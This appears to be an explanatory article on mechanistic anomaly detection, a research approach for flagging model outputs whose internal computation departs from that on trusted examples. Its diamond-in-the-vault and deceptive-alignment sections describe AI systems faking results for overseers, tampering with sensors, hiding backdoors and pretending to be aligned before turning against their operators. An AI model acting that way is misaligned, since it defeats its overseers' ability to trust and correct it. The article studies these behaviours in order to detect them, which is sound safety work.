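# Mechanistic anomaly detection: flagging unusual internal computation at deployment instead of predicting generalisation in advance

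## Two ways to deal with unforeseen behaviour

Mechanistic anomaly detection supervises a machine-learning model while people are using it. A detector compares the internal computation behind each new output with the model's computation on examples its developers trust, and flags the output when the two differ, even if the input looks normal. Paul Christiano set out the idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment. His opening example is a diamond in a vault, filmed by cameras that a thief could tamper with. The main alternative to anomaly detection is to predict before release how the model will behave on inputs nobody has tried.

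Both approaches address the same problem, which is that a good score in training is weak evidence that a model will behave well on different inputs after release. A modern model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations controlled by millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs score well on a large set of examples. The inputs in these examples, and how often each occurs, make up the training distribution. The inputs the model receives after release make up the deployment distribution. Researchers call a difference between the two "distribution shift".

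Good performance in training does not determine how a network will behave on new data. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes formally how two parameter settings, θ₁ and θ₂, can both perform well on the training data but produce different outputs on the test data. Which one training arrives at depends on the network's inductive biases (the kinds of solution it tends towards) and on chance factors such as its random starting parameters.

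### The CoinRun agent

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game with program-generated levels in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. After 200 million time steps of training on 100,000 levels, the agents reliably reached the coin.

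When the researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. Going to the coin and going right had earned the same rewards throughout training, and the agent had learned something much closer to going right.

In a later replication in *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a conventionally trained agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins, and it collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A scripted policy that only cycled at random through rightward moves and jumps collected it by accident in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think better dodging of monsters and lava could plausibly explain the difference of 3.63 percentage points, and they show the trained agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. Their paper promotes a proprietary algorithm, but these two figures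 do not depend on it. Langosco and colleagues' agents also missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that could not see it, so a weak attraction to the coin remains possible.

"Go right" is only a guess at what the agent learned, because "go to the wall" fits the same training levels. To tell the two apart, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through, and it carried on through the wall in all 114 cases. However, the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. One training run thus produced two different wrong targets, and neither was visible in the training score.

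Misgeneralisation here means competent but unintended behaviour on inputs unlike the training data, from a model that did well in training. Shah and colleagues describe an agent in a three-dimensional world that got stuck near the top of the map when they turned its view upside down. This failure to generalise is not misgeneralisation, because the agent was not competently pursuing an unintended goal. Distinguishing the two kinds of failure takes a separate measurement. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports one for a simulated mouse that earns reward by opening chests and needs keys to do so. The test mazes had at most three chests within reach, so a mouse carrying more than three keys was probably over-valuing keys rather than just lost.

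The phenomenon also occurs outside games. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, with ten worked dialogues in which it had to ask for the values of exactly two unknown variables before evaluating an expression. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" It had learned to ask at least one question before answering.

Misgeneralisation can also occur when the reward is well chosen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes it from misspecification, where the goal that developers set poorly represents what they want. The CoinRun reward was correct, but the training levels included no case in which the right rule and the wrong one led to different behaviour. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the general point that when more than one goal fits the training environment, the agent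 may learn one that its developers did not intend.

Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the CoinRun agent's behaviour on moved coins by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. But a developer would make this change only if they already suspected that the coin's position mattered. Predicting generalisation in advance and flagging unusual computation at deployment are both meant for ambiguities that nobody has thought to remove.

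### Forecasting and flagging

Prediction in advance means forecasting a model's behaviour from the model itself and perhaps a description of the inputs it will meet. For CoinRun, a useful forecast would be that the agent will still run to the right-hand end if the coin is anywhere else. The evidence for a forecast can come from inside the network or from its training history. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied small networks similar to language models. They used the parts of familiar inputs that each network drew on to forecast which of two rules it would follow on unfamiliar inputs. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used the sequence of tasks in an agent's training to forecast which of two objects it would head for in a new maze.

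A forecast applies to the model as a whole. If developers forecast bad behaviour, they can retrain the model on the kind of input that causes it, restrict what people may use the model for, or not release it. Li and colleagues compare such forecasts to engineering tolerances, the specified edge cases in which an instrument may fail.

Flagging at deployment takes a model, a set of trusted examples and one new input, and returns a score. The steps are:

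1. Run the model on the trusted examples and record something about its internal computation.
2. Run it on the new input and record the same thing.
3. Compute how far the second record departs from the first.
4. If the score exceeds a threshold chosen beforehand, act on that one output.

Acting on a flag can mean stopping the output, deferring the decision to someone else, or sending the case for review. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested deferral on CoinRun by letting the agent hand individual moves to an expert, but methods that read the agent's internal state did not react to the moved coin. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) considers a less drastic use, in which developers discard or investigate suspect episodes before training on them.

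A flag can also lead to retraining. Christiano suggests shutting down a model that turns against its operators and retraining it on the offending case. He says this would be inadequate if a temporary shutdown could itself cause a catastrophe, or if nobody could judge the case properly even after it was flagged.

The strongest reason to prefer flagging is that the detector has access to the actual input. Consider a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An auditor who examines the model "at rest" must establish whether any possible input contains such a trigger. A detector at deployment receives the trigger together with the model and only has to recognise that the computation is different. ARC expects the detector's task to be "radically easier". The drawbacks are that the warning comes only once the model is in service, and that it carries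 less information than a forecast. A forecast describes a behaviour that someone can judge to be good or bad, whereas a high anomaly score shows only that the computation was different, so someone still has to find out whether the difference matters.

### What a detector measures

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer and computes a new list. These intermediate numbers are called activations. They differ for every input, whereas the parameters stay fixed after training, so most detectors start from the activations.

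A mechanism is the part of a model's internal computation that produces a given behaviour on a given input. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, give the example of an image classifier with a backdoor. It can produce the same output, "airplane", by different mechanisms, depending on whether it is responding to the features of an airplane or to a small checkerboard pattern that someone has added to the picture as a trigger.

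Activations are only indirect evidence of a network's mechanisms. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that a widely used family of tools for decomposing networks can identify which internal features are active on an input, but not which mechanisms are, because the network's parameters implement the mechanisms. A detector that reads activations therefore depends on the assumption that a change of mechanism will also change the activations.

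The trusted set is a collection of examples on which the developers believe the model gives good outputs for the intended reasons. They can build it without listing possible failures. In Keenan and colleagues' formal set-up, the defender knows nothing about how the model was trained, and the trusted set alone defines what counts as normal. Good outputs are not enough to qualify an example for the set, because a model can give them for the wrong reason, as the CoinRun agent did on its training levels.

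To compare detectors, researchers need a measure that does not depend on where anyone sets the threshold. The usual one is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a detector scores a random anomalous input above a random normal one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose a detector gives three normal inputs the scores 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two anomalous inputs the scores 0.5 and 0.9. There are 3 × 2 = 6 ways to pair a normal input with an anomalous one. The anomaly at 0.9 outscores all three normal inputs. The anomaly at 0.5 outscores two of them and loses to the one at 0.6. That makes five wins out of six, an AUROC of about 0.83. (A tie would count as half a win.)

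Anyone who deploys the detector still has to pick a threshold. At 0.4 this one catches both anomalies but raises one false alarm, and at 0.7 it raises no false alarms but misses an anomaly. The AUROC also doesn't reflect how rare anomalies are. A detector that catches 90% of anomalies and wrongly flags 1% of normal inputs would be very good, but if one input in 10,000 is anomalous, it will raise about a hundred false alarms for every anomaly it catches.

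### Two meanings of "online"

The words "online" and "offline" are confusing in this literature because they refer to two unrelated distinctions. One is between methods that judge each input as the model handles it ("online") and methods that forecast behaviour before deployment ("offline"). "Flagging at deployment" and "prediction in advance" are clearer names for these.

Johnston and colleagues also use "online" and "offline", but to describe what a detector may learn from. Their "online" detectors have only trusted data, while their "offline" detectors also get unlabelled test inputs, some normal and some anomalous. Better names here are single-input scoring and batch scoring. The batch gives a detector more information, since a pattern that is common among the test inputs but absent from the trusted ones may stand out even when no single input does. Johnston and colleagues compare batch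 scoring to a situation where developers can wait to collect examples of bad behaviour and improve the detector as they go. Single-input scoring is for cases where they need to catch the behaviour the first time. Both methods score inputs that the model has already processed, so even an "offline" detector in this sense does not predict anything in advance.

### Unusual inputs and unusual computations

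Ordinary anomaly detection is an old technique. A factory, for example, measures its widgets and does not sell any that lie several standard deviations from the average on a couple of measurements. Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, uses this comparison in an interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP. He explains that the mechanistic version instead measures how the model arrives at its output.

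An input can be unusual without making the model's computation unusual. In Xu's example, a model that has learned to add receives two numbers larger than any in its training data. If it adds them by the same algorithm, there is no unusual computation to flag, though a detector that looked only at the inputs might well flag them.

The opposite case is a model that checks the date before every action and behaves well only before day 50. Training covers days 1 to 40, so the check always comes out true. On day 50 it comes out false for the first time, and a different part of the model controls its behaviour. The request may match an earlier one word for word. The date is new, but so is the date on day 45, when the check still comes out true. The difference on day 50 is that a step inside the model that was constant on all the trusted data now has another value. Xu would want a detector to flag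 that step without knowing what the model is about to do.

He concedes that the same policy would produce false alarms. For example, a model trained only on data from before 2024 may contain a harmless internal quantity that changes when the year does. Filan raises the opposite problem, that describing the model's reasoning too abstractly could hide real anomalies. At a high enough level of description, somebody who learns chess after other board games is still reasoning in the same way, but so is a model that waits for its chance to take over and then takes it.

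## The original proposal: does the usual explanation still apply?

Xu's false alarms and Filan's chess player both show why a detector needs some way to decide which differences in a model's reasoning matter. Christiano and Xu's proposal, which ARC published in November 2022, uses the trusted data to decide. Developers first find an explanation for the model's behaviour on that data. For each new input, the detector then checks whether that explanation still accounts for the output.

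The proposal grew out of earlier work on eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras. The predicted footage may then look fine even though the model contains the information that the footage is false. ELK is the problem of getting that information out.

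Something similar happened on a small scale when OpenAI tried to train a robot arm to grasp a ball, an example Neyman (2023) recalls in *Heuristic Arguments*. The arm learned to place itself between the ball and the camera so that it looked as if it was grasping the ball. A second camera at another angle would have solved this, but Neyman, a researcher at ARC, doubts that better oversight will always be enough, because an advanced AI could learn to exploit whatever gaps remain. He hopes that the AI's activations will differ between doing a task and faking it, even when everything the overseers can observe is the same.

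### The diamond in the vault

In Christiano's diamond-in-the-vault example, the model is very good at predicting what the cameras will see over the next hour. The trusted set consists of situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does.

"The diamond appears to stay" is a very specific prediction. It covers millions of pixels, the views from different cameras have to agree, and the diamond has to look the same from frame to frame. This would hardly ever happen by chance, so there should be an explanation.

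One explanation is that the developers trained the model to match reality, and real diamonds stay where they are. ARC instead wants a "mechanistic explanation", which refers only to the model's parameters and inputs. This explanation will vary from model to model. A simple predictor might treat objects as basic things with stable properties, and a more complex one might simulate light reflecting off atoms.

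Suppose the model is of the complex type. The usual explanation, which Christiano calls π, is that the diamond's atoms stay in place, so the light they reflect stays the same. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the predicted image does not change, but π no longer applies, because the atoms did not stay in place. The image is the same because the robber studied the diamond and made a fake that reflects light in the same way. If the robber tampers with the cameras instead, π fails at a different step, because the cameras no longer pick up light from the diamond.

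π would still fail even if the copy were exact down to the last atom. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances are too weak to move them, but here someone engineered an enormous disturbance to leave their arrangement unchanged. Christiano suspects that nobody could steal the diamond and still have it appear on camera for the normal reason. If an action did preserve the normal reason, he thinks one could plausibly define it as not stealing the diamond.

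### The general problem

To state the problem for any model, Christiano combines the model and the property of interest into one function, f, which takes an input and returns a number. In the vault, f(x) could be 1 if the model predicts that the diamond will appear on camera in situation x, and 0 if not. D is the trusted set, and E[f] is the average of f over D. Given a new input x\*, the task is to find how much of the deviation f(x\*) − E[f] comes from the same reasons that f varies on D, and how much comes from new ones.

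For example, suppose the diamond appears in half of the predictions on D, so E[f] = 0.5, and whether the diamond is really there explains all of this variation. On a new input, f(x\*) = 1, a deviation of +0.5. If the model's internal forecast is that the diamond will stay, the usual reason explains the whole deviation. If the forecast is a theft with faked footage, the usual reason would have given f = 0, a deviation of −0.5, so something new must explain the difference.

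Neyman explains why ARC does not simply look for unusual activations. A basic outlier test treats every direction in which the activations can vary as equally important, although some affect the model's behaviour far more than others. An anomaly may also show up only in a combination of activations, such as the product of three of them. ARC would therefore look for features of the activations that causally explain the model's good performance on D, and use the same features to predict its performance on x\*. If these features are not enough to predict that the model does well on x\*, the detector flags x\*.

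Nobody has to understand these features. The simplest case is a circuit that ARC writes as C(x) = A(x) or B(x), which outputs 1 if either part does. Suppose A is 1 when the diamond is there, and B is 1 when someone has covered the lens with a picture of the diamond. On the trusted data B is always 0, so an explanation containing only A accounts for every output. If the diamond is missing and the lens is covered, A is 0 but C is still 1. The explanation cannot account for this, so the detector flags it.

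The detector would do the same without the labels on A and B. This separates the proposal from interpretability research, which tries to work out in human terms what the parts of a network do. People would still have to choose the trusted set, but they would not need to understand the explanation. They also would not need to study B, which would be hard if they had no idea how anyone might tamper with the cameras.

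### The decision rule

Any given behaviour of a large network probably has many overlapping reasons. Tampering may be one of them, even though the trusted set contains none. If there was a small chance of tampering in the situations the set came from, a full explanation of the model's predictions would include it. The developers would have a list of reasons without knowing which were bad.

ARC deals with this by assuming the worst. In the simplest version, the reasons never overlap, and each accounts for a known share of the behaviour on trusted data. The rule has five steps:

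1. List the reasons and their shares.
2. Choose a small number, ε (epsilon), that is larger than the total share of all the bad reasons.
3. Call a set of reasons "plausibly good" if together they explain at least 1 − ε of the behaviour.
4. For the new input, find the least that any plausibly good set explains of the output.
5. If this amount is too low, treat the output as abnormal.

The rule works because the set of all truly good reasons is always one of the plausibly good sets. That set leaves out only the bad reasons, which add up to less than ε. The amount in step 4 can therefore never be higher than what the good reasons explain, so the developers get a lower limit without having to identify any bad reasons.

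Suppose there are five reasons why the diamond appears on camera, with shares of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01. The table shows what happens to a new input where the diamond appears entirely because of one of them.

| Reason | Share | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes near the vault | 0.60 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The lock stops an intruder | 0.25 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
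| A guard turns an intruder away | 0.10 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The alarm scares an intruder off | 0.04 | Passes | Passes | Flagged |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.01 | Passes | Flagged | Flagged |

With ε at 0.02, a plausibly good set has to explain at least 0.98 of the behaviour. All five reasons together explain 1.00, and the set without tampering explains 0.99, so both qualify. No other set does, because leaving out the alarm would bring the total down to 0.96. If the new input is due to tampering, the set without tampering explains none of it, so the minimum is 0 and the rule flags the input. If the input is due to the alarm, both sets explain it fully, so the input passes.

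With ε at 0.05, the requirement drops to 0.95, and a plausibly good set can also leave out the alarm, so the rule flags both kinds of input. With ε at 0.005, no reason can be left out, so the rule doesn't flag tampering. This ε breaks the condition in step 2 because it is below tampering's true share.

An output can also have mixed causes. If the lock accounts for 70% of it and tampering for 30%, the minimum at ε = 0.02 is 0.7, and someone has to decide whether that is too low.

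Real explanations do not divide so neatly into separate reasons. Christiano's general version uses "sub-explanations", which keep some of the mechanisms in π and ignore the others. He says a lot depends on which sub-explanations the rule allows. Choosing one should be like picking terms out of a sum, not like training a classifier that can sort individual cases arbitrarily. If the choice were that free, some sub-explanation would always cover all the trusted data and leave out only the new input, so the rule would flag every new input.

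### False alarms from rare reasons

At ε = 0.05, the rule flags a good reason in the table only because it is rare. This problem can get much worse when there are many harmless causes. Christiano imagines a behaviour with a billion equally important causes, all harmless, and ε set to one in a billion. The same thing happens with 100 causes that each have a share of 0.01, if ε is also 0.01. A plausibly good set can then leave out any one of the causes, so the rule flags every input that is due to a single cause, even though bad reasons make up less than 1% of the total.

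ARC considers this kind of error mild and manageable. It suggests making ε smaller, which requires a cleaner trusted set, or having the AI propose a range of plans whose reasons are distributed much as they are in the trusted data. With such a range, leaving out one cause in a hundred would lose only about a hundredth of the effect across all the plans.

Xu described a simpler policy in his interview with Filan. Developers list every mechanism that was active on the trusted data, flag anything else, inspect it, and add the harmless cases to the list. If new inputs come from the same distribution as a million trusted samples, he expects a false-alarm rate of around one in a million, because a mechanism that never appeared in those samples probably occurs less than about once in a million inputs. However, this reasoning only works for one mechanism at a time. If a model has thousands of rare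 mechanisms, their small probabilities add up, and the detector could raise false alarms much more often.

### A legitimate new defence

More trusted data does not help when the situation is new. Christiano considers three ways in which the diamond can appear safe: nobody tries to steal it, someone tries and a clever defence stops them, or someone tampers with the sensors. If the trusted data contains no attempted robberies, the first successful defence is a new reason for the diamond to appear on camera. The rule may then flag a creative but legitimate defence as readily as tampering.

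In a comment on ARC's post, Vaniver argued that this is the typical important case. Someone who wants an AI to find a safe cure for a cancer has no earlier cures to compare it with, so there is no normal reason for the patient to recover. Christiano replied that the patient can be healthy for a new reason, as long as they appear healthy on camera for the normal reason.

Xu makes the same distinction when Filan asks what would happen if the devil turned up and the AI had to beat him at chess to keep the diamond. Xu accepts that winning a chess game is probably a different mechanism from building a wall. He wants the detector to ignore how the AI kept the diamond in the vault and check only whether the camera shows the diamond because it is there.

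ARC also argues that a detector with this fault would still be useful. An AI could find plans that no human would understand but in which the diamond still appeared on camera for the usual reason. And when the aim is to catch a model turning against its operators, it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation for human review.

### Adding a second sensor

Christiano sees no way to fix the problem with only one sensor. The diamond being safe and the diamond appearing on camera are points on the same chain of causes, so "the normal reason the camera shows a diamond" does not single out either one. He proposes adding a pressure plate under the diamond. The detector can then look for the point where the causes of the two readings meet, which is the diamond itself.

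In Xu's example, the diamond is present in half of the trusted cases, so the camera and the plate each report it half the time. Both report it together in 50% of cases, because the same diamond causes both readings. If the readings were independent, both would report it in only 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases. Any good explanation of the trusted data has to account for this gap.

The decision rule then gets an extra condition. The detector still starts with the sets of reasons that explain at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases in which both sensors report a diamond, but it now keeps only the sets that also explain each sensor's reading separately on the new input. Among these, it looks for the set that explains the least about why both sensors report a diamond together.

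An explanation can account for two readings separately without explaining why they occur together, because Xu does not require it to draw every logical consequence of its parts. It only has to include the connections it needs to account for, say, 99.9% of the variation on the trusted data. Faults that affect both sensors at once were so rare in that data that an explanation can assume they never happen and still account for almost all the variation.

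This assumption separates the two cases:

- **Tampering.** A fault in the camera explains the camera's reading, and a fault in the plate explains the plate's. The explanation can leave out the possibility of both at once, so it does not account for the two readings together. The detector flags the input.
- **A new defence.** To explain either reading, the explanation has to include the fact that the defence kept the diamond safe. The trusted data already forces it to include the fact that a safe diamond sets off both sensors together. It therefore accounts for the joint reading, and the input passes.

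In the version Xu gave Filan, a robber is coming and the AI can pull any of five levers at a cost of $1 each. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber. The fourth makes one sensor report a diamond, and the fifth does the same for the other sensor. A planner that optimizes only for both sensors reporting a diamond will fake the reports for $2 rather than spend $3 on the wall. With the extra condition, the detector should reject the $2 plan and accept the wall, although neither was in the trusted data.

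Filan objects that an AI's plan can itself be a common cause. If a capable AI wants both sensors to report a diamond, both probably will, and this one fact explains both readings. Xu answers that an explanation has to describe in more detail how the action works, including how the AI manipulated each sensor, but he says he finds this area confusing. The argument is clearer if the model only predicts outcomes and does not choose the actions. The objection also seems to apply to a human accomplice who tampers with both sensors, since the accomplice's plan would link the two readings in the same way.

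Changing the sensors also causes problems. If someone adds a sixth camera to a system with five, the explanation still refers only to the original five. Xu proposes that the developers collect a new trusted set that covers all six. He thinks this works if the sensors change gradually, so that the developers can use the old cameras to check the new one.

ARC said in 2022 that the remedy looked plausible for the simple kinds of explanation it was studying. Whether it works in general depends on how explanations work and how they assign credit for an output, and ARC had mostly put the idea aside until it knew more about both.

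### Models that turn deceptive after release

Christiano hopes that the same method will help with deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because it expects this to serve a goal of its own. His example is a model that predicts videos but chooses its outputs to increase the number of paperclips in the world. In training, it concludes that it has to predict accurately to survive. After release, it decides to give false answers to help a robot rebellion that would produce more paperclips.

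Vikrant Varma objected in the comments on ARC's post that the deceptive reasoning also causes the model's good behaviour in training, so it would be part of the usual explanation. Christiano's reply is easier to follow with some notation. Let b(x) be the model's honest answer and s(x) its strategic one. Let h(x) be its decision about which to give, with 1 for honest and 0 for strategic. The output is then:

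f(x) = h(x) · b(x) + (1 − h(x)) · s(x)

On the trusted set, h(x) is always 1, so the output is always b(x). An explanation that replaces the decision with the constant 1 therefore accounts for all the variation on trusted data, which makes it plausibly good for any ε. On the day the model turns, h(x\*) is 0, so the output is s(x\*), but the simplified explanation gives b(x\*). An explanation that included the decision would cover both cases, but the rule uses the plausibly good explanation that accounts for the least, so it flags the output. The same reasoning applies to the date check that Xu wants to flag on day 50.

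One could still say that the model acts for the same reason throughout, to get more paperclips. The method fails if the explanation can stop there. For the method to work, the explanation must also cover why honest answers served that goal on the trusted data, including the model's conclusion that it could not yet get away with lying.

The trusted set also can't be fully trusted here, because the model was already deceptive when it produced those good outputs and the developers were wrong about its reasons. The detector would treat the pretence as normal and could only catch the moment when the model stopped pretending. Christiano's warning that shutdown and retraining may not be enough when the stakes are high applies to that moment.

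### Is there always a difference to find?

The proposal assumes that when a model produces the same output for a different reason, some explanation will fit the trusted cases but not the new one. Ramana Kumar questioned this in the comments on ARC's post. A model that seems to contain the idea of object permanence may instead contain a group of circuits that behaves like object permanence on the trusted data but fails to elsewhere. The usual explanation could then still apply after the diamond had gone.

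Christiano answered that it does not matter if some explanations cover both cases, as long as one explanation covers only the trusted cases. He asked for a concrete example in which no such explanation exists, and said he had not been able to construct such an example.

Christiano did give an example of two mechanisms that might have been impossible to tell apart. A simple test for whether a number n is prime checks whether xⁿ leaves the same remainder as x when divided by n. Every prime passes, but so do some rare non-primes called Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561 (3 × 11 × 17). A small change to the test separates these from the primes, but if no quick method could, the test would give the same answer for two different reasons that nobody could efficiently distinguish. Christiano did not know of any case with two clearly distinct mechanisms and no efficient way of telling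 them apart, but he could not prove that none exists. A follow-up, ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, gives some reasons to think such cases are possible in theory and considers four ways of dealing with sensor tampering if they are.

Kumar also argued that the proposal is unfalsifiable, because if the model "knows" that the diamond is gone, the usual explanation fails by definition, so nothing could count as a counterexample. Christiano disagreed, replying that researchers could look for a counterexample, such as a model that carries out a complex plan to tamper with sensors while no explanation separates this from its normal behaviour. He added that once researchers have a working method for finding explanations, they can test it.

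ARC suggested several such tests. Backdoor detection is the cleanest, because the researchers know which inputs trigger the planted behaviour. The defender has to commit to a detection method before the attacker chooses the backdoor, which makes the test hard.

Other tests use differences that arise naturally in language models. For example, a character in a model's story may get a factual question wrong because the model can't answer it correctly, or because the model is writing a character who doesn't know the answer. A detector trained only on cases of the first type should be able to flag the second.

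The diamond problem also has a miniature version in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. Two sensors go off 200 steps apart, normally because one glider, a moving pattern, has passed over both. The detector has to flag cases where two separate gliders happen to produce the same timing.

### What became of the proposal at ARC

ARC has also worked on an easier variant. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) describes "safe distillation", which applies when the knowledge developers want from the model has a formal specification. A slow, trusted model could provide that specification. The detector would then have to flag cases where a faster model's answers differed from the slow model's, without running the slow model.

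The full proposal has not become a working method. In 2023, Xu told Filan that the most likely outcome was that "we just get nothing", but that if it worked at all, it would probably handle new situations as well as familiar ones. Michael Winer's June 2026 overview of ARC's research lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan. He writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he cannot say how it would work. Some of his colleagues remain optimistic, but the work is mostly on hold.

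ARC's main plan is now closer to predicting generalisation in advance. In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), Christiano describes ARC's aim as finding explanations of a model's behaviour in training, using them to predict how the model will generalise, and using those predictions to improve the training objective. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He still believes explanations could help developers reward a result only when it has the right cause. ARC has done little work on this recently because he expects the main obstacle to be finding explanations at all.

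## Attempts to define an explanation of model behaviour

ARC's proposal depends on what counts as an explanation. A proof would be the strictest choice, but proofs may be infeasible even for simple properties of very small networks. Running the model on thousands of inputs is easy, but shows only how the model behaves, not why. ARC wants something between the two, an argument that a computer can check but that may later turn out to be wrong.

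### Heuristic arguments

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from how mathematicians make educated guesses. Their main example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random whole number between 1 and N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Calculating how often x and x + 2 are both prime is very hard. But if we treat the two events as independent, the probability is about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² twin primes up to N.

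The same reasoning gives the same answer for x and x + 1, but that answer is badly wrong because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Anyone who notices this has to discard the estimate. For twin primes, the known corrections are smaller. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other corrections lower that chance, and the net effect is an increase of about 30%.

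These estimates follow the "presumption of independence", which means treating two quantities as unrelated until a heuristic argument gives a reason to revise that assumption. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument is never final, because a later argument can reverse its conclusion.

A "heuristic estimator" is a program that does the revising. It takes a precisely defined quantity X and some arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and returns a best guess, Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ). Christiano and colleagues list six properties it should have. For example, the guess for a sum should equal the sum of the guesses, repeating an argument should not change the guess, and the guess should not be negative if an argument proves that X cannot be. They knew of no estimator with all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) continues the search by treating each argument as an observer to whom the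 estimate has to look reasonable.

Sampling is also a kind of heuristic estimator, but it doesn't explain a circuit's output. If a circuit outputs 1 on 1,000 random inputs, that is better evidence that it nearly always outputs 1 than any heuristic argument could be, but the results would look the same whichever mechanism produced them. ARC therefore wants "deductive" arguments, which start from the circuit's structure and work forwards to its output.

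The explanation should also be short. Checking all 2ⁿ possible n-bit inputs could "explain" why a circuit always outputs 1, but each of the 2ⁿ checks would seem to succeed by coincidence. Christiano and colleagues suggest scoring an explanation π of a fact φ by log Ẽ(φ, π) − |π|, where |π| is the explanation's length, though they think this exact formula is too crude. Some penalty for length would still help anomaly detection, because a short explanation has less room for mechanisms that never operate on the trusted data.

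### A worked example of covariance propagation

Take two independent random inputs, z₁ and z₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1 and following the usual bell curve. The model is the formula

f = (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂)

and the task is to estimate the average of f without running it. Under the presumption of independence:

1. The first factor, z₁ + z₂, has mean 0 + 0 = 0.
2. The second factor, 1 + z₂, has mean 1 + 0 = 1.
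3. The product therefore has an estimated mean of 0 × 1 = 0.

However, both factors contain z₂, so they tend to rise and fall together. Covariance measures this tendency. It is the average of (X − mean of X) × (Y − mean of Y), and the exact rule for a product is

E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

The two factors share only z₂, which has variance 1, so their covariance is 1. The revised estimate is 0 × 1 + 1 = 1, which is exactly right.

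Covariance propagation repeats this calculation through a whole circuit, one addition or multiplication at a time. In a faster version, an explanation lists the pairs of quantities whose covariance the estimator should track, and the estimator sets all other covariances to 0. In Xu's example of the two diamond sensors, the covariance is 0.25, which is the gap between the predicted 25% and the true 50%.

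Christiano and colleagues' calculation is about averages, but a detector has to evaluate a single input. The same algebra also works for single inputs. Multiplying out gives f = (z₁ + z₂) + z₂² + z₁z₂. The covariance comes from z₂², which averages 1, while the other two parts average 0. The table compares two inputs that both give f = 6, which is 5 above the average.

| Source of the deviation | z₁ = 0, z₂ = 2 | z₁ = 2, z₂ = 1 |
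|---|---|---|
| First factor is above its mean (z₁ + z₂) | 2 | 3 |
| Both factors depend on z₂ (z₂² − 1) | 3 | 0 |
| z₁ and z₂ happen to have the same sign (z₁z₂) | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 5 |

The outputs are identical, but the covariance term explains 3 of the 5 units for one input and none for the other. An explanation containing only the first two rows would leave 2 units unexplained for the input on the right. A detector couldn't flag every remainder, because z₁z₂ is rarely exactly 0 even on normal inputs, so it would need an estimate of the remainder's usual size. In a real network, we would also have to choose which of an enormous number of such terms to include in the explanation.

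Leaving terms out of an explanation can lead to impossible estimates. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, X and Y have a covariance of 0.9, and so do Y and Z. The explanation omits the covariance of X and Z, so the estimator sets it to 0. Its estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then 1 + 4 + 1 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, although a square cannot be negative. A better default here is to guess 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the missing covariance, which raises the estimate to 0.42. But the same problem arises with relations among larger groups of quantities, and Christiano and colleagues knew of no remedy for those cases that avoided an exponential increase in computing time.

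### Causal scrubbing

The main rival definition comes from causal scrubbing, a method developed by Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. A researcher proposes an explanation that specifies which features of the input matter to each part of the model. The researcher then runs the model with some activations replaced by activations from other inputs, chosen so that the change should make no difference if the explanation is right. The explanation passes if the model performs as well as before.

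A detector could use a scrubbed model much as it would use a heuristic argument. The scrubbed model should reproduce the original's success on normal inputs, but not when the original succeeds for a new reason.

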